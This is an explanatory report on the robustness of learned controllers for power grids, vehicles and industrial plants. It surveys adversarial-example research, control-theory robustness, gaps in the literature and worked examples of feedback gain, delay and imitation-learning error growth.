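# Robustness of machine-learning control systems in power grids, transport and industry

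## Learned controllers and the two meanings of robustness

Power grids, railways, cars and factories run on control systems, which measure a physical process and issue commands to keep it where people want it. Engineers call the process the plant, even when it is a vehicle or a network of wires. The controller is the device or program that turns measurements into commands. Traditionally, an engineer writes the controller's rule, often starting from equations for the plant. In a learned controller, a machine-learning algorithm fits the rule to recorded data or simulated experience. Researchers now build learned controllers for voltage regulation, power-line switching, traffic signals, vehicles and industrial machinery, partly because good equations can be hard to obtain. For instance, an electricity distributor often lacks an accurate model of its local wiring.

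A controller is robust if it keeps working acceptably when something goes wrong, such as a drifting sensor, a stuck valve, weather unlike anything in the training data, or a reading somebody has tampered with. Resilience is a different property, the ability to recover after performance has dropped. But machine-learning researchers and control engineers use different technical definitions of "robust", and a controller can meet either one while failing the other.

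### One turn of the loop

A distribution feeder is the local line that carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. The voltage at every point along it should stay between about 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal voltage, and rooftop solar makes this harder. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how panels exporting a lot of power push the voltage up, possibly past 1.05, and how heavy demand at night can pull it below 0.95. The inverters that connect the panels to the grid can counteract these changes by injecting or absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing any net work but does raise or lower the voltage.

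Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, write an approximate model of this plant in one line:

v = v₀ + Rp + Xq

Here v₀ is the voltage at the substation, p is the ordinary (active) power that homes and panels inject, q is the reactive power, and R and X express how strongly each of them moves the voltage. On a real feeder v, p and q are lists with one entry per connection point, or bus, and R and X are tables. A simple conventional controller takes one more line:

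next q = current q − K × (v − target)

The number K is the gain, which sets how hard the controller pushes back for a given error.

This example follows one full cycle for a single house at noon on a sunny day, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic: X = 0.1, K = 5 and a target voltage of 1. The sensor measures 1.06, which the controller here takes as its estimate of the true voltage. The controller computes a correction of −5 × 0.06 = −0.3, which means absorbing 0.3 units more reactive power. The inverter is the actuator, the part that physically carries out this command. The voltage then falls by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the next reading is 1.03. Another cycle brings it to 1.015.

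That second reading was 1.03 because of what the controller did. In this arrangement, called a closed loop, the controller's commands change the plant and so change the controller's next measurements. A program that labels photographs has no such loop, because calling a cat a dog doesn't change the next photograph. On the feeder, a bad command affects the controller's next input, and the gain helps determine whether the error then shrinks or grows.

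Every step is messier in practice. In the problem that Wang and colleagues define, the controllers act every three minutes, demand shifts between actions, and the sensors add random error. Each inverter's controller works from a short history of readings from only its own region of the network, which is a rough form of estimation. The actuators are also limited, because active power from the panels uses up part of an inverter's fixed total capacity and leaves the controller the least room to act when the panels produce the most. Wang and colleagues size their inverters 20 per cent above the panels' peak output, and their capacity formula implies that at full sun an inverter keeps only about 55 per cent of its night-time reactive range.

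### Learning by trial and reward

The conventional rule above has one number to tune at each bus, but a learned rule can have far more. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, report that one winner of a 2020 contest in running a simulated grid used a neural network with millions of such numbers. These are set by training rather than by hand. In reinforcement learning (RL), a training program tries actions, receives a score after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to higher scores. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the controller's observations to its actions.

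Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the plant can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, do this for a small feeder. Their state includes the bus voltages, the positions of the capacitor switches and the charge in the batteries. The actions are to switch capacitors in or out and to set the batteries' power. The reward falls with electrical losses, needless switching and hard use of the batteries. The same framing applies to a transmission grid. Serré and colleagues describe one that advances in five-minute steps, 288 a day, with over 70,000 discrete actions for rearranging the network.

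Training looks for the policy π with the largest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

In this formula, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything random. The discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Wang and colleagues set it at 0.99. With three-minute steps, a reward one hour away keeps about 82 per cent of its weight, and a reward 12 hours away keeps about 9 per cent.

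Much of the judgement that an engineer would have put into the rule goes into the reward instead, and the results are sensitive to the reward's design. Wang and colleagues tried three penalties for voltage that strays from the target. All three express the same goal and differ only in shape, for example in how lightly they penalise small deviations inside the permitted band. The same algorithms performed differently under each penalty, and a different shape worked best on each of three test networks. A penalty also discourages violations without ruling them out. If it is too weak, a policy can get a higher reward by breaking a voltage limit to reduce power losses. Akter and Nazaripouya therefore take the voltage limits out of the reward and cap the expected total of violations, though this still permits violations on some days.

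Both teams trained and tested their controllers in simulation, because trial and error on a live feeder would cause over-voltages in people's houses. A policy can still fail in the simulator it learned from. On their largest network, with 322 buses, Wang and colleagues found that the learned controllers pushed reactive power in the wrong direction on a winter day, which raised both the losses and the voltage deviation. There had been no attack or component failure, and they suspect the cause was using one policy for all seasons.

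### A small change that flips a label

The best-known failure of a machine-learning model under disturbance comes from image classification, where there is no plant to control. An image classifier takes an image, as a list of pixel values, and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier return a label of their choosing. A person could hardly see the changes they found, yet the network labelled a whole row of altered pictures "ostrich" after labelling the originals correctly. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

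A common way to pose the problem is this:

find a change d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

The bars stand for some measure of size (a norm), ε is the limit on it, and researchers call d a norm-bounded perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, measured d by the largest change to any single pixel. They argued that the label should stay the same because, if no pixel changes by more than the camera or the file format can register, nothing worth responding to has changed. They fooled a leading classifier of the time with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

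They also explained why such small changes to the input can have such a large effect. Suppose that a score inside the network is a weighted sum of n inputs, and that the weights have average size m. If every input changes by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. Each pixel changes only slightly, but a photograph can have a hundred thousand inputs or more, so the total change in the score can be large.

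Adversarial changes to an input work because their direction is chosen. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could barely read them, and a network still classified about half correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A test with random noise can therefore be a very poor guide to the worst case. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term evasion for attacks that feed adversarial examples to a model already in use.

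### The two definitions

In machine learning, a model is robust if its output stays correct when its input changes slightly. An adversarial example is the opposite case, in which a slight change makes the output wrong. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives a more general definition, in which a model is robust if its response to a disturbed input is similar or identical to its response to the original. The white paper also points out that robustness then depends on what "small" and "perturbation" mean.

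Control engineers worry instead that their equations for the plant are wrong. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese have the engineer specify a set of plants, any of which might be the real one. A controller has robust stability if the loop settles for every plant in the set, and robust performance if it also performs acceptably for every one.

Their example is a motor that positions the tip of a flexible beam. When the beam is modelled as rigid, a certain controller looks excellent, bringing the tip to its target in a fraction of a second. When the beam's bending is added to the equations, the same controller makes the loop unstable, because it acts fast enough to excite vibrations that the rigid model left out. A second controller, designed to tolerate those vibrations, passes the stability test but is about a thousand times slower, judging by the two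 sets of equations. The first controller fails even though the sensor works perfectly and there is no attacker, because the plant differs slightly from its designer's model.

A controller can be insensitive to small input changes and still fail to keep the plant within limits, and the reverse is also possible. A voltage controller that ignores its sensors and always issues the same command is unaffected by input changes, but the voltage drifts out of limits when solar output rises. A household thermostat keeps the room comfortable even though, at its threshold, a tiny change in the reading switches the command from off to on, which would count as fragility in a classifier. A classifier has a right answer for each input, but many different commands may keep a feeder within its voltage band, and how good a command was depends on what the plant does next.

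A racing drone trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss champion by half a second, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), but human pilots easily outflew such drones once the organisers had altered the track slightly. The drones' surroundings no longer matched their training, and a guarantee about small input changes, such as perturbed pixels, would not have covered that.

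Both traditions study the worst case, but control theory did so first. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cite John Doyle's 1978 result that controllers optimal for average random noise can be arbitrarily fragile to small changes in the plant. Designing for the worst case gives provable robustness but tends to make the controller overcautious, like the slow beam. Lee and colleagues combine both kinds of disturbance in one model, where random noise and an adversary push on the plant at every step. The adversary's total effort over the run is limited. Unlike an adversary that makes a single change d to a single image, it can save its effort for the moment when a push does most harm and react to everything that has happened so far.

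A method can also apply the two definitions in sequence. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) first bounds how far a disturbed input can shift a model's prediction, then uses a robust controller that treats that range as uncertainty about the plant. The prediction bound alone would not establish whether the control loop stays stable.

### How much authority a model holds

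How much harm a wrong output can do depends on what stands between it and the actuators. Models that only forecast or sense are at the low end of this range. The National Academies note that car factories use machine learning to monitor product quality and predict when equipment will need maintenance. A missed defect is costly, but the model doesn't operate any machinery directly.

A model that advises an operator has somewhat more authority. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. The tool presents evidence for and against several possible actions, so control-room staff can compare them rather than only accepting or rejecting one recommendation.

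Further up the scale, a model chooses set-points, which are target values that a conventional controller then maintains from moment to moment. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier voltage-control design of this type, in which the learned agents pick a reference voltage and an engineer-designed inner loop tracks it. Their own agents are at the top of the scale and command the inverters' reactive power directly.

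The transport example at the top is lane keeping, where the car's software steers and the driver has to be ready to take over. The National Academies call it "ML-supported", which doesn't specify what the learned part does. The model may only find the lane markings while a conventional controller turns the wheel. That is nominally a sensing job, but if no person checks the result before the wheel moves, the model has much more authority than the word "sensing" suggests. The perception system also had this authority in the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the National Academies, it kept switching between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

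## Why robustness research concentrated on perception

The software in the Tempe car failed at perception, the job of turning raw sensor data such as camera images into a label or an estimate. Most published robustness research is about models that do this job. Far less of it tests models that decide what a breaker, valve or traffic signal should do next. Nobody has measured the difference across the whole literature, but several partial counts all show more research on perception.

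### The counts

Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, kept a list meant to include every paper on adversarial examples. The list had over 1,000 papers according to his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019. It had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, a notice from the research group at Waseda University in Japan that now continues the list. The group trained a text classifier on Carlini's entries to find new papers, and by 1 September 2026 it had found another 2,806.

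The continuation groups papers by month, not by application, so any estimate of the share about control has to rest on titles. Waseda University lists 226 papers for August 2026. Among the 145 that its classifier scored highest, seven titles (about 5 per cent) concern robots driven by models that process images or language. None concerns a controller for a grid, a traffic network or an industrial plant. The closest concern detectors that monitor power systems or industrial equipment, which raise alarms but don't control anything. Finding none among 145 is striking, even though the method is rough. One month is a small sample, a paper can contain a control experiment that its title doesn't mention, and a classifier trained on Carlini's list gives higher scores to papers that resemble those already on it.

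Controllers are more likely to appear in research on deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) lists 28 papers that attack such policies. Twelve used Atari video games, and all twelve included Pong. Two involved an energy or water system. One disturbed the energy management of an electric vehicle, so that it burned too much fuel or ran its battery flat, and the other falsified the cost signals a reservoir controller was learning from. Twenty-one of the 28 attacks changed what the policy observed. Only three changed its actions, although in a real plant the wires and actuators that carry its commands can also fail.

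Ilahi and colleagues' own tables suggest that they overstate the case when they say very few defences exist for policies that observe something other than images. Of the ten papers they list under adversarial training (training on disturbances chosen to do harm), only three used Atari games. Several of the others used small simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the policy normally receives a few positions and speeds rather than images. The survey includes little work on infrastructure, and most of its policies are for playing games, balancing poles and finding a way through mazes.

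Little had changed five years later. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers mainly work from 2021 onwards. Nine of the 24 papers in its table of attacks used Atari games, and none used a power grid, a water system or traffic signals. Three used a "grid world", which is a maze drawn on squares. Six involved the action channel, but two of those only observed a policy's actions in order to copy it, without altering them. At least six papers appear in both surveys, so the 2025 table partly repeats the earlier one.

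It also misses existing work. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, cite attacks on learned controllers for network switching, voltage regulation and the relief of overloaded lines, none of which Wu and colleagues include. Tjhay and colleagues still agree that robustness research has mainly been about computer vision. But they rely on the survey by Ilahi and colleagues to describe the shortage of work on other inputs, so their agreement adds less independent evidence than it might seem.

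Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, approaches the question from engineering. The title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey, and the subject is cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Bulusu sorts every fault or attack by its origin, the layer of the system where it appears and the kind of effect it has. That gives 54 possible combinations, which a summary map reduces to six regions:

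| Disturbance | Example | Research coverage |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker falsifies sensor values | Fake GPS or lidar signals | High |
| An attacker alters or delays network messages | Replayed commands | Moderate |
| An attacker tampers with a device's built-in software | Deliberately induced hardware faults | Moderate |
| The controller's settings no longer suit the plant | A drone with a new payload and old settings | Moderate |
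| Wear or drift makes the plant differ from its model | A weakening actuator | Low to moderate |
| Something changes the physical process itself | Manipulated electrical loads | Low |

Bulusu assigned these levels by judgement, gives no number of papers for any of them, and cites only 25 references. The search also started from well-known attacks on sensors, including false GPS signals and sounds that disrupt a drone's gyroscope, so it was bound to find a lot about sensors. The map is best read as one informed person's impression, though it agrees with the counts.

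### Why images were easier to study

An image classifier is about the most convenient target a robustness researcher could ask for. Large sets of labelled photographs are free to download. The researcher changes each photograph by no more than a fixed amount, runs the classifier once and counts the wrong labels. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the usual measure:

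attack success rate = misclassified altered inputs ÷ all altered inputs

Almost every part of this recipe is harder to apply outside images, starting with the fixed limit on the size of a change. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for such a limit relied on pixel changes too small for a camera to register. That argument doesn't carry over to tables of data, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues, who reviewed attacks on models that use them. In a loan application, changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single entry but should change the answer. Entries also constrain one another, as when total debt has to equal the sum of the separate debts. Power-grid measurements are similar. A breaker is either open or closed, and the power flowing into a junction has to match the power flowing out. Even a numerically tiny change can be obviously false if it breaks such a rule.

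*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) gives a different reason not to borrow the limit from image research. That limit lets an attacker change every input slightly at once, in perfect coordination, whereas someone who breaks into an industrial plant is more likely to gain control of a few sensors or actuators. The argument is persuasive for a plant with scattered instruments, but less so where all the readings pass through one control room, since an attacker there could in principle alter many of them together.

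Tables of data offer a rough test of how much the size limit matters, because they keep the other conveniences. Public data sets exist, each row has a right answer, and the model runs once. Yet Dyrmishi and colleagues found only 53 papers that introduced new attacks on such models, compared with the 13,697 papers on Carlini's list. His list also includes papers on defences, but that can hardly explain a ratio of more than 250. Researchers also stayed close to the original recipe, aiming 58 of the 61 attacks in those papers at classifiers. Only three targeted any other kind of model, a category that includes models that output a quantity, as many controllers do. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest as possible reasons that data sets for predicting quantities are scarcer and that classification is simpler to study.

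Counting wrong outputs is a poor way to measure an attack's effect once a model acts repeatedly. Wu and colleagues point out that an attack on a policy may need many steps to show its effect. Timing also matters. Ilahi and colleagues describe an attack that disturbed only a quarter of a game-playing policy's inputs and achieved the same results as earlier, less selective attacks. Counting wrong outputs would have made it look much weaker than those attacks.

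A further difficulty on a grid is that nobody can say for certain what the right action was. Tjhay and colleagues therefore test a policy that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines by running it on true measurements and again on disturbed ones. They record how much total reward it loses, how often it picks a different action and how many steps pass before the grid fails. Because two different actions can do nearly the same thing, they also score how similar the actions are. For example, if two actions each make two changes at the same substation, with one change in common and the others unrelated, they score 0.5 for matching changes and 1 for matching substations, for an average of 0.75.

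This is sensible, but it isn't equivalent to checking a label, because the policy's undisturbed action may have been a bad one and a different action could be an improvement. Measuring lost reward or time to failure avoids that problem, but any flaw in the reward also affects a score based on it. There is also little official guidance. Tjhay and colleagues note that the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, which defines robustness properties for AI, mainly suits classification and the prediction of quantities.

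Scarce data is a more familiar explanation, but it is only partly well founded. Bulusu notes that the software built into industrial devices is often proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess. Ilahi and colleagues report the argument that trial-and-error learning on physical hardware is slow and dangerous. But researchers have had grid simulators for years. The grid contest that Serré and colleagues describe ran in 2020, and Wang and colleagues' voltage-control tests appeared in 2021. Someone who wanted to attack a learned grid controller in 2022 didn't need a utility's permission or its data, yet the 2025 survey still contains no grid. The obstacle with simulators is more a lack of expertise than a lack of data, because users have to understand power flow to judge whether a result makes sense, which Pong doesn't require.

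### Separate fields and the self-driving car

People with that expertise mostly belong to a different research community. In *What We've Learned to Control*, written after about five years of work between machine learning and control, Recht (2020) describes robust control as "a rather encrypted literature", with plenty of mathematics but often no clear statement of why a problem matters or what feedback can't achieve. Recht asks control theorists to explain their basic ideas better, and faults machine-learning theorists for neglecting control methods that work.

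The split between fields makes it hard to know what others have done. The 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues collected came from 46 venues. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no comprehensive review of attacks on deep reinforcement learning, five years after Ilahi and colleagues had produced one. If researchers can miss an earlier survey of their own topic, they can easily miss a study by power engineers. So the split probably reduces the amount of work on learned controllers and also makes it look smaller than it is.

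Self-driving cars also kept research focused on perception. Recht calls them a key motive for research on learning and autonomy, and recalls that fleets of them were supposed to arrive in 2020. A car's vision model is an image classifier, or something close to one, in a machine that can kill people, so researchers could work on physical safety while still studying images. Cars may explain why later work on physical systems stayed focused on vision, but they can't explain how the subject began, because Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper was about odd properties of neural networks, not cars. The Waseda group keeps a separate list on the security of physical AI, going back to 2013. Waseda University describes its scope as autonomous driving, drones, robotics and embodied AI, which don't easily cover a substation or a chemical plant.

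Researchers may also have had few learned controllers worth attacking. Recht compares two robots playing ball-in-a-cup. One used reinforcement learning, with two cameras and three days of training, and had a wastepaper basket as its cup. The other played with the standard toy, using one camera and model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead with equations for the system being controlled and replans at every step. Two demonstrations aren't enough to establish which method is better, but an engineer who had watched both would have been reluctant to put a neural network in charge of a substation.

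### Is the gap real?

These counts arguably measure the wrong thing because they omit work from control theory. Control theorists began studying robustness decades earlier, but their papers use different terms and so don't appear on lists of papers about adversarial examples. Besides robust controllers like those designed for the flexible beam, Bulusu describes controllers that retune themselves as the plant changes and controllers that stay stable when some sensors report arbitrary values.

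Machine-learning researchers have sometimes spent years reaching conclusions that control engineers had already reached. Recht's group studied how best to control a system whose equations are unknown, using the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook problem in which the equations are linear and the controller minimizes a sum of squares. They found that, given enough data, the best method was to estimate the equations and then act as if the estimate were exactly right, which engineers had been doing since the mid-1960s.

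Robust reinforcement learning is a substantial field too. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes the opposite imbalance, in which earlier studies had reported robust behaviour from reinforcement learning in control and robotics, but few people had tried using it to make image classification robust. Ilahi and colleagues cover policies trained against destabilising opponents, changes in friction and mass, and disturbed actions. Some of this work draws directly on control theory.

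These are good points, but they give little assurance about a neural network that controls a feeder. According to Bulusu, most work in control theory assumes a fixed controller that people can interpret. (Bulusu's survey left out pure control theory unless it bore on resilience, so we can't tell from it how many exceptions there are.) Classical theory also assumes that disturbances stay within bounds. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) gives the example of drones, which a changed payload or a vibration at the wrong frequency can push outside the range their controllers were designed for, even if nobody has tampered with the software.

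Most classic control methods, Recht explains, assume that errors in the estimated state of the system being controlled either follow a bell curve or stay under a uniform limit. A vision model's errors do neither. Establishing a uniform limit with ordinary machine-learning analysis would require densely sampling all possible scenarios in advance, which isn't practical. A good average score doesn't help much either. The best image classifiers at the time were 88.5 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and Recht contrasts this with the failure rates of around one in a billion that safe autonomy requires.

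Robust reinforcement learning does deal with neural networks, but its weakness is in what researchers have tested it on. In the survey by Ilahi and colleagues, the test beds are mainly Atari games, balancing tasks, simulated walking and hopping figures, and a car-racing simulator. Success on these tasks is evidence that a training method can work, but weak evidence that it would work on a power distribution feeder, because the tasks do not include protective relays, operators or neighbours whose voltage the controller could disturb.

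The gap is therefore smaller than a count of papers suggests. There is plenty of research on robust controllers and a fair amount on robust neural-network policies, but few studies test how a neural-network controller handles disturbances when it runs in a loop with a realistic grid, signal network or plant.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work addresses these obstacles directly. Besides their substitutes for a correct answer, Tjhay and colleagues redefine an invisible change in terms that suit a grid. When an attack consists of small, calculated changes to the measurements, they cap each change at 10 per cent, because an earlier study had reported that the grid's own consistency checks can't detect changes up to that size. One of their simulated attackers can also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which the cap doesn't cover. The cap is based on what the plant's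 operators could notice, which is a better basis than the sensitivity of a camera.

Machine-learning researchers are coming to control largely through computer vision. The seven robot papers among the August 2026 titles concern systems that take in images or written instructions and produce movements. This is a real change from labelling photographs, but the methods and attacks still come largely from vision and language research. As a result, robots are entering the literature much faster than voltage regulators are.

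Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, still find that most attacks on physical systems target single components, particularly perception. They try to model the system as a whole. Their example is a self-driving car that is always in one of a few states, such as lane keeping, decelerating, passing, parking or stopped, and uses different learned models in each. An attacker wants the car to stop. In every state the attacker picks an action to induce and succeeds with probability α. Otherwise the car does what it would have done anyway:

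chance of a given next state = α × (1 if the induced action leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (its normal chance)

Adding a reward for reaching the "stopped" state makes the attack a Markov decision process of its own, so standard methods can find the attacker's best policy. The attacker's best move during lane keeping depends on models the car isn't using at that moment. If the models that govern parking are easier to fool than those that govern deceleration, the attacker does better by pushing the car towards parking first.

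This is work in progress on a toy example, with assumed probabilities and no vehicle. Choi and colleagues also leave out attacks that cause a third action nobody intended. But their example includes the car's response to hazards, which a test of the vision model alone would miss. A false obstacle can bring the car to a halt if it reacts to hazards by slowing down, but may only make it change lanes and drive on if it tends to keep moving.

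## How feedback changes the effect of an error

The harm an error does depends on how the controller responds, as with the car and the false obstacle. We can show this in a plant with only one measured quantity by calculating the harm from a given sensor error, then changing only the controller and calculating it again.

### One plant and four gains

Take a plant that drifts away from its target if nobody controls it:

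x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t)

Here x is the deviation from the target and u is the command. With no command, the deviation grows by 10 per cent a step. The sensor reports x + d, where the error d can differ at every step but its size never exceeds ε. The controller pushes back in proportion to what it reads, with gain k:

u(t) = −k(x(t) + d(t))

Putting this command into the plant's equation gives

x(t+1) = (1.1 − k)x(t) − k d(t)

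So each step keeps a fraction 1.1 − k of the old deviation and adds at most kε of new deviation. Later steps multiply that new deviation by 1.1 − k again and again, so all the contributions together come to at most kε(1 + |1.1 − k| + |1.1 − k|² + …). If |1.1 − k| is less than 1, the starting deviation fades away and the series has a finite sum:

long-run |x| ≤ kε / (1 − |1.1 − k|)

The condition holds for gains between 0.1 and 2.1. Below 0.1, the controller's correction is smaller than the plant's drift. With k = 0.05, the deviation still grows by 5 per cent a step, which multiplies it by about 130 in 100 steps even if the sensor is perfect. Above 2.1, the controller overshoots the target by more than the original deviation. With k = 2.2, a deviation of 1 becomes −1.1, then 1.21, and keeps growing in size. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that negative feedback is not the same as stability, and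 that a designer has to shape the size and timing of the response as well as get its direction right.

The table gives the long-run deviation for four gains inside the stable range.

| Gain k | Fraction kept, 1.1 − k | Worst case | If the sensor error is constant | If the error flips sign every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.99 | 11ε | 11ε | 0.06ε |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2ε | 2ε | 0.11ε |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε | 0.4ε |
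| 2.0 | −0.9 | 20ε | 1.05ε | 20ε |

The sensor is equally inaccurate in every row, but the worst case ranges from 1.2ε to 20ε. The most damaging kind of error also changes with the gain k. Slow sensor drift is dangerous at k = 0.11 but nearly harmless at k = 2.0, where a rapidly alternating error is dangerous instead. The best possible gain is k = 1.1, with a worst case of 1.1ε.

The usual test for an image classifier would misrank these controllers. Changing the input by ε moves the output by kε, so k = 0.11 looks the most robust of the four, although its worst case in the loop is about nine times that of k = 0.6. A short trial would also miss the low gain's weakness, which only appears later. After ten steps of constant error, starting on target, the deviation is 1.05ε with k = 0.11 and 1.2ε with k = 0.6. Random noise produces similar results for both gains, with independent errors of standard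 deviation σ causing deviations of about 0.78σ and 0.69σ respectively.

The effect of an error depends on gain in robots too. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) replayed identical sequences of commands to simulated robot arms with the same random noise added, varying only the gains of the low-level controllers that move the joints. Arms with soft, heavily damped joints mostly still completed the task, while arms with stiff joints failed.

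### One step late

Now suppose that each measurement reaches the controller one step late. The command becomes −k(x(t−1) + d(t−1)), and the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − kx(t−1) − k d(t−1)

We can check whether the loop settles by leaving out the sensor error and looking for patterns in which the deviation is multiplied by a fixed number z at each step. These patterns satisfy z² − 1.1z + k = 0, and the loop settles only if both solutions have magnitude below 1. Their product is k, so k must be below 1, while the lower limit remains 0.1.

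A single step of delay cuts the stable range of gains from 0.1–2.1 to 0.1–1. Gains of 2.0 and 1.1 are now unstable. The gain of 1.1, which was the best choice without delay, produces swings that grow by about 5 per cent a step. A gain of 0.6 is still stable, but its worst case rises from 1.2ε to about 2.6ε. The worst cases for 0.2 and 0.11 stay at 2ε and 11ε, so 0.2 is now a better choice than 0.6.

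A control loop can fail because of timing even when every measurement and command is correct. Bulusu points out that a controller proven stable at its assumed sampling rate can lose that guarantee when an operating-system task overruns and lengthens the delay. A test that only compares the controller's outputs with the correct outputs would miss this.

### Copying an expert

Most learned controllers have no explicit gain. Many are trained by imitation learning, which fits a policy to recordings of an expert, often a person, so that it reproduces the expert's actions in each recorded state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, identified a flaw in treating this as ordinary prediction. Ordinary prediction assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in training, but a policy's own actions determine which states it encounters next.

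Suppose a policy trained to imitate an expert disagrees with the expert with probability e in the states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that over T steps, the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most eT². If the same error probability applied to T independent predictions, such as labelling T photographs, the expected number of mistakes would be eT. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected extra penalty for the policy is at most 10, and the expected number of mislabelled photographs is 0.1.

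The square arises because one mistake can lead to many more. A mistake may take the policy to a state that the expert never visited, where the recordings give no guidance, and the policy may then go wrong at every remaining step. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is about 0.001, and it can make all 101 − t steps from there to the end wrong. Adding this up over all 100 steps gives about 5 mistakes, which is half the ceiling but 50 times the figure for photographs. In this scenario, roughly one run in ten goes wrong, and the policy gets about half the steps in such a run wrong on average.

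The bound is for the worst case, though Ross and colleagues note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. The bound is much lower if the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. If each mistake adds at most u to the total cost, the bound is euT, or 0.5 when u = 5. But e must then be the error rate in the states the learned policy itself reaches, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, collects that information by running the policy, asking the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retraining on the enlarged data set.

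The analysis so far counts each action as either right or wrong. That suits a choice between "brake" and "don't brake", but a controller that outputs a number, such as a valve position, will almost never match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a model can be very close to the expert on average and still have an error rate of 100 per cent by this measure, so the older bounds guarantee nothing.

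Their own results show that the error can grow faster than quadratically. They study plants where a disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the plant is left alone and when the expert controls it. They prove that even there, a smooth deterministic policy learned only from recordings can have an error in use that is 1.05^H times its training error, where H is the number of steps. This holds up to a constant factor and a cap on the total error. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. If the plant can be unstable when left alone, the factor is 2^H, which passes 1,000 in ten steps. No method that learns only from such recordings can avoid this factor in general.

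A variation on the scalar plant gives the intuition. Suppose the expert kept x at zero throughout, so the recordings look the same whether the plant multiplies deviations by 1.1 or by −1.1. A controller with gain k leaves |1.1 − k| of each deviation in the first case and |1.1 + k| in the second, and no value of k makes both smaller than 1. An expert who knows which plant it is can control either. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof for stable plants needs at least two dimensions, but it also uses a pair of plants that look identical in the recordings and need different corrections after an error.

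These theorems concern the hardest plants in a family and don't establish how common such plants are. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one such plant. As training went on, the policy's prediction error on held-out data fell, but its deviation in closed loop rose. Random commands did better than every learned policy they tried, because that plant settles on its own.

They also prove that if the learned policy and the plant together form a stable loop, the error in use is at most a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task lasts. The number of steps matters only when the loop does not shrink errors. The multiple contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is roughly the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step. The scalar bound has the same form, with |1.1 − k| in place of ρ.

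### A policy that looked robust

The mismatch between input tests and behaviour in the loop also appears in neural-network policies. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated robot arms on human demonstrations of tasks such as moving a can, and added random noise to the can's reported position, a common way to make a policy less sensitive to bad readings. By the usual measure, this worked. One type of policy, trained with 24 millimetres of noise, responded to a shifted reading only about 9 per cent as strongly as the same type trained on clean readings.

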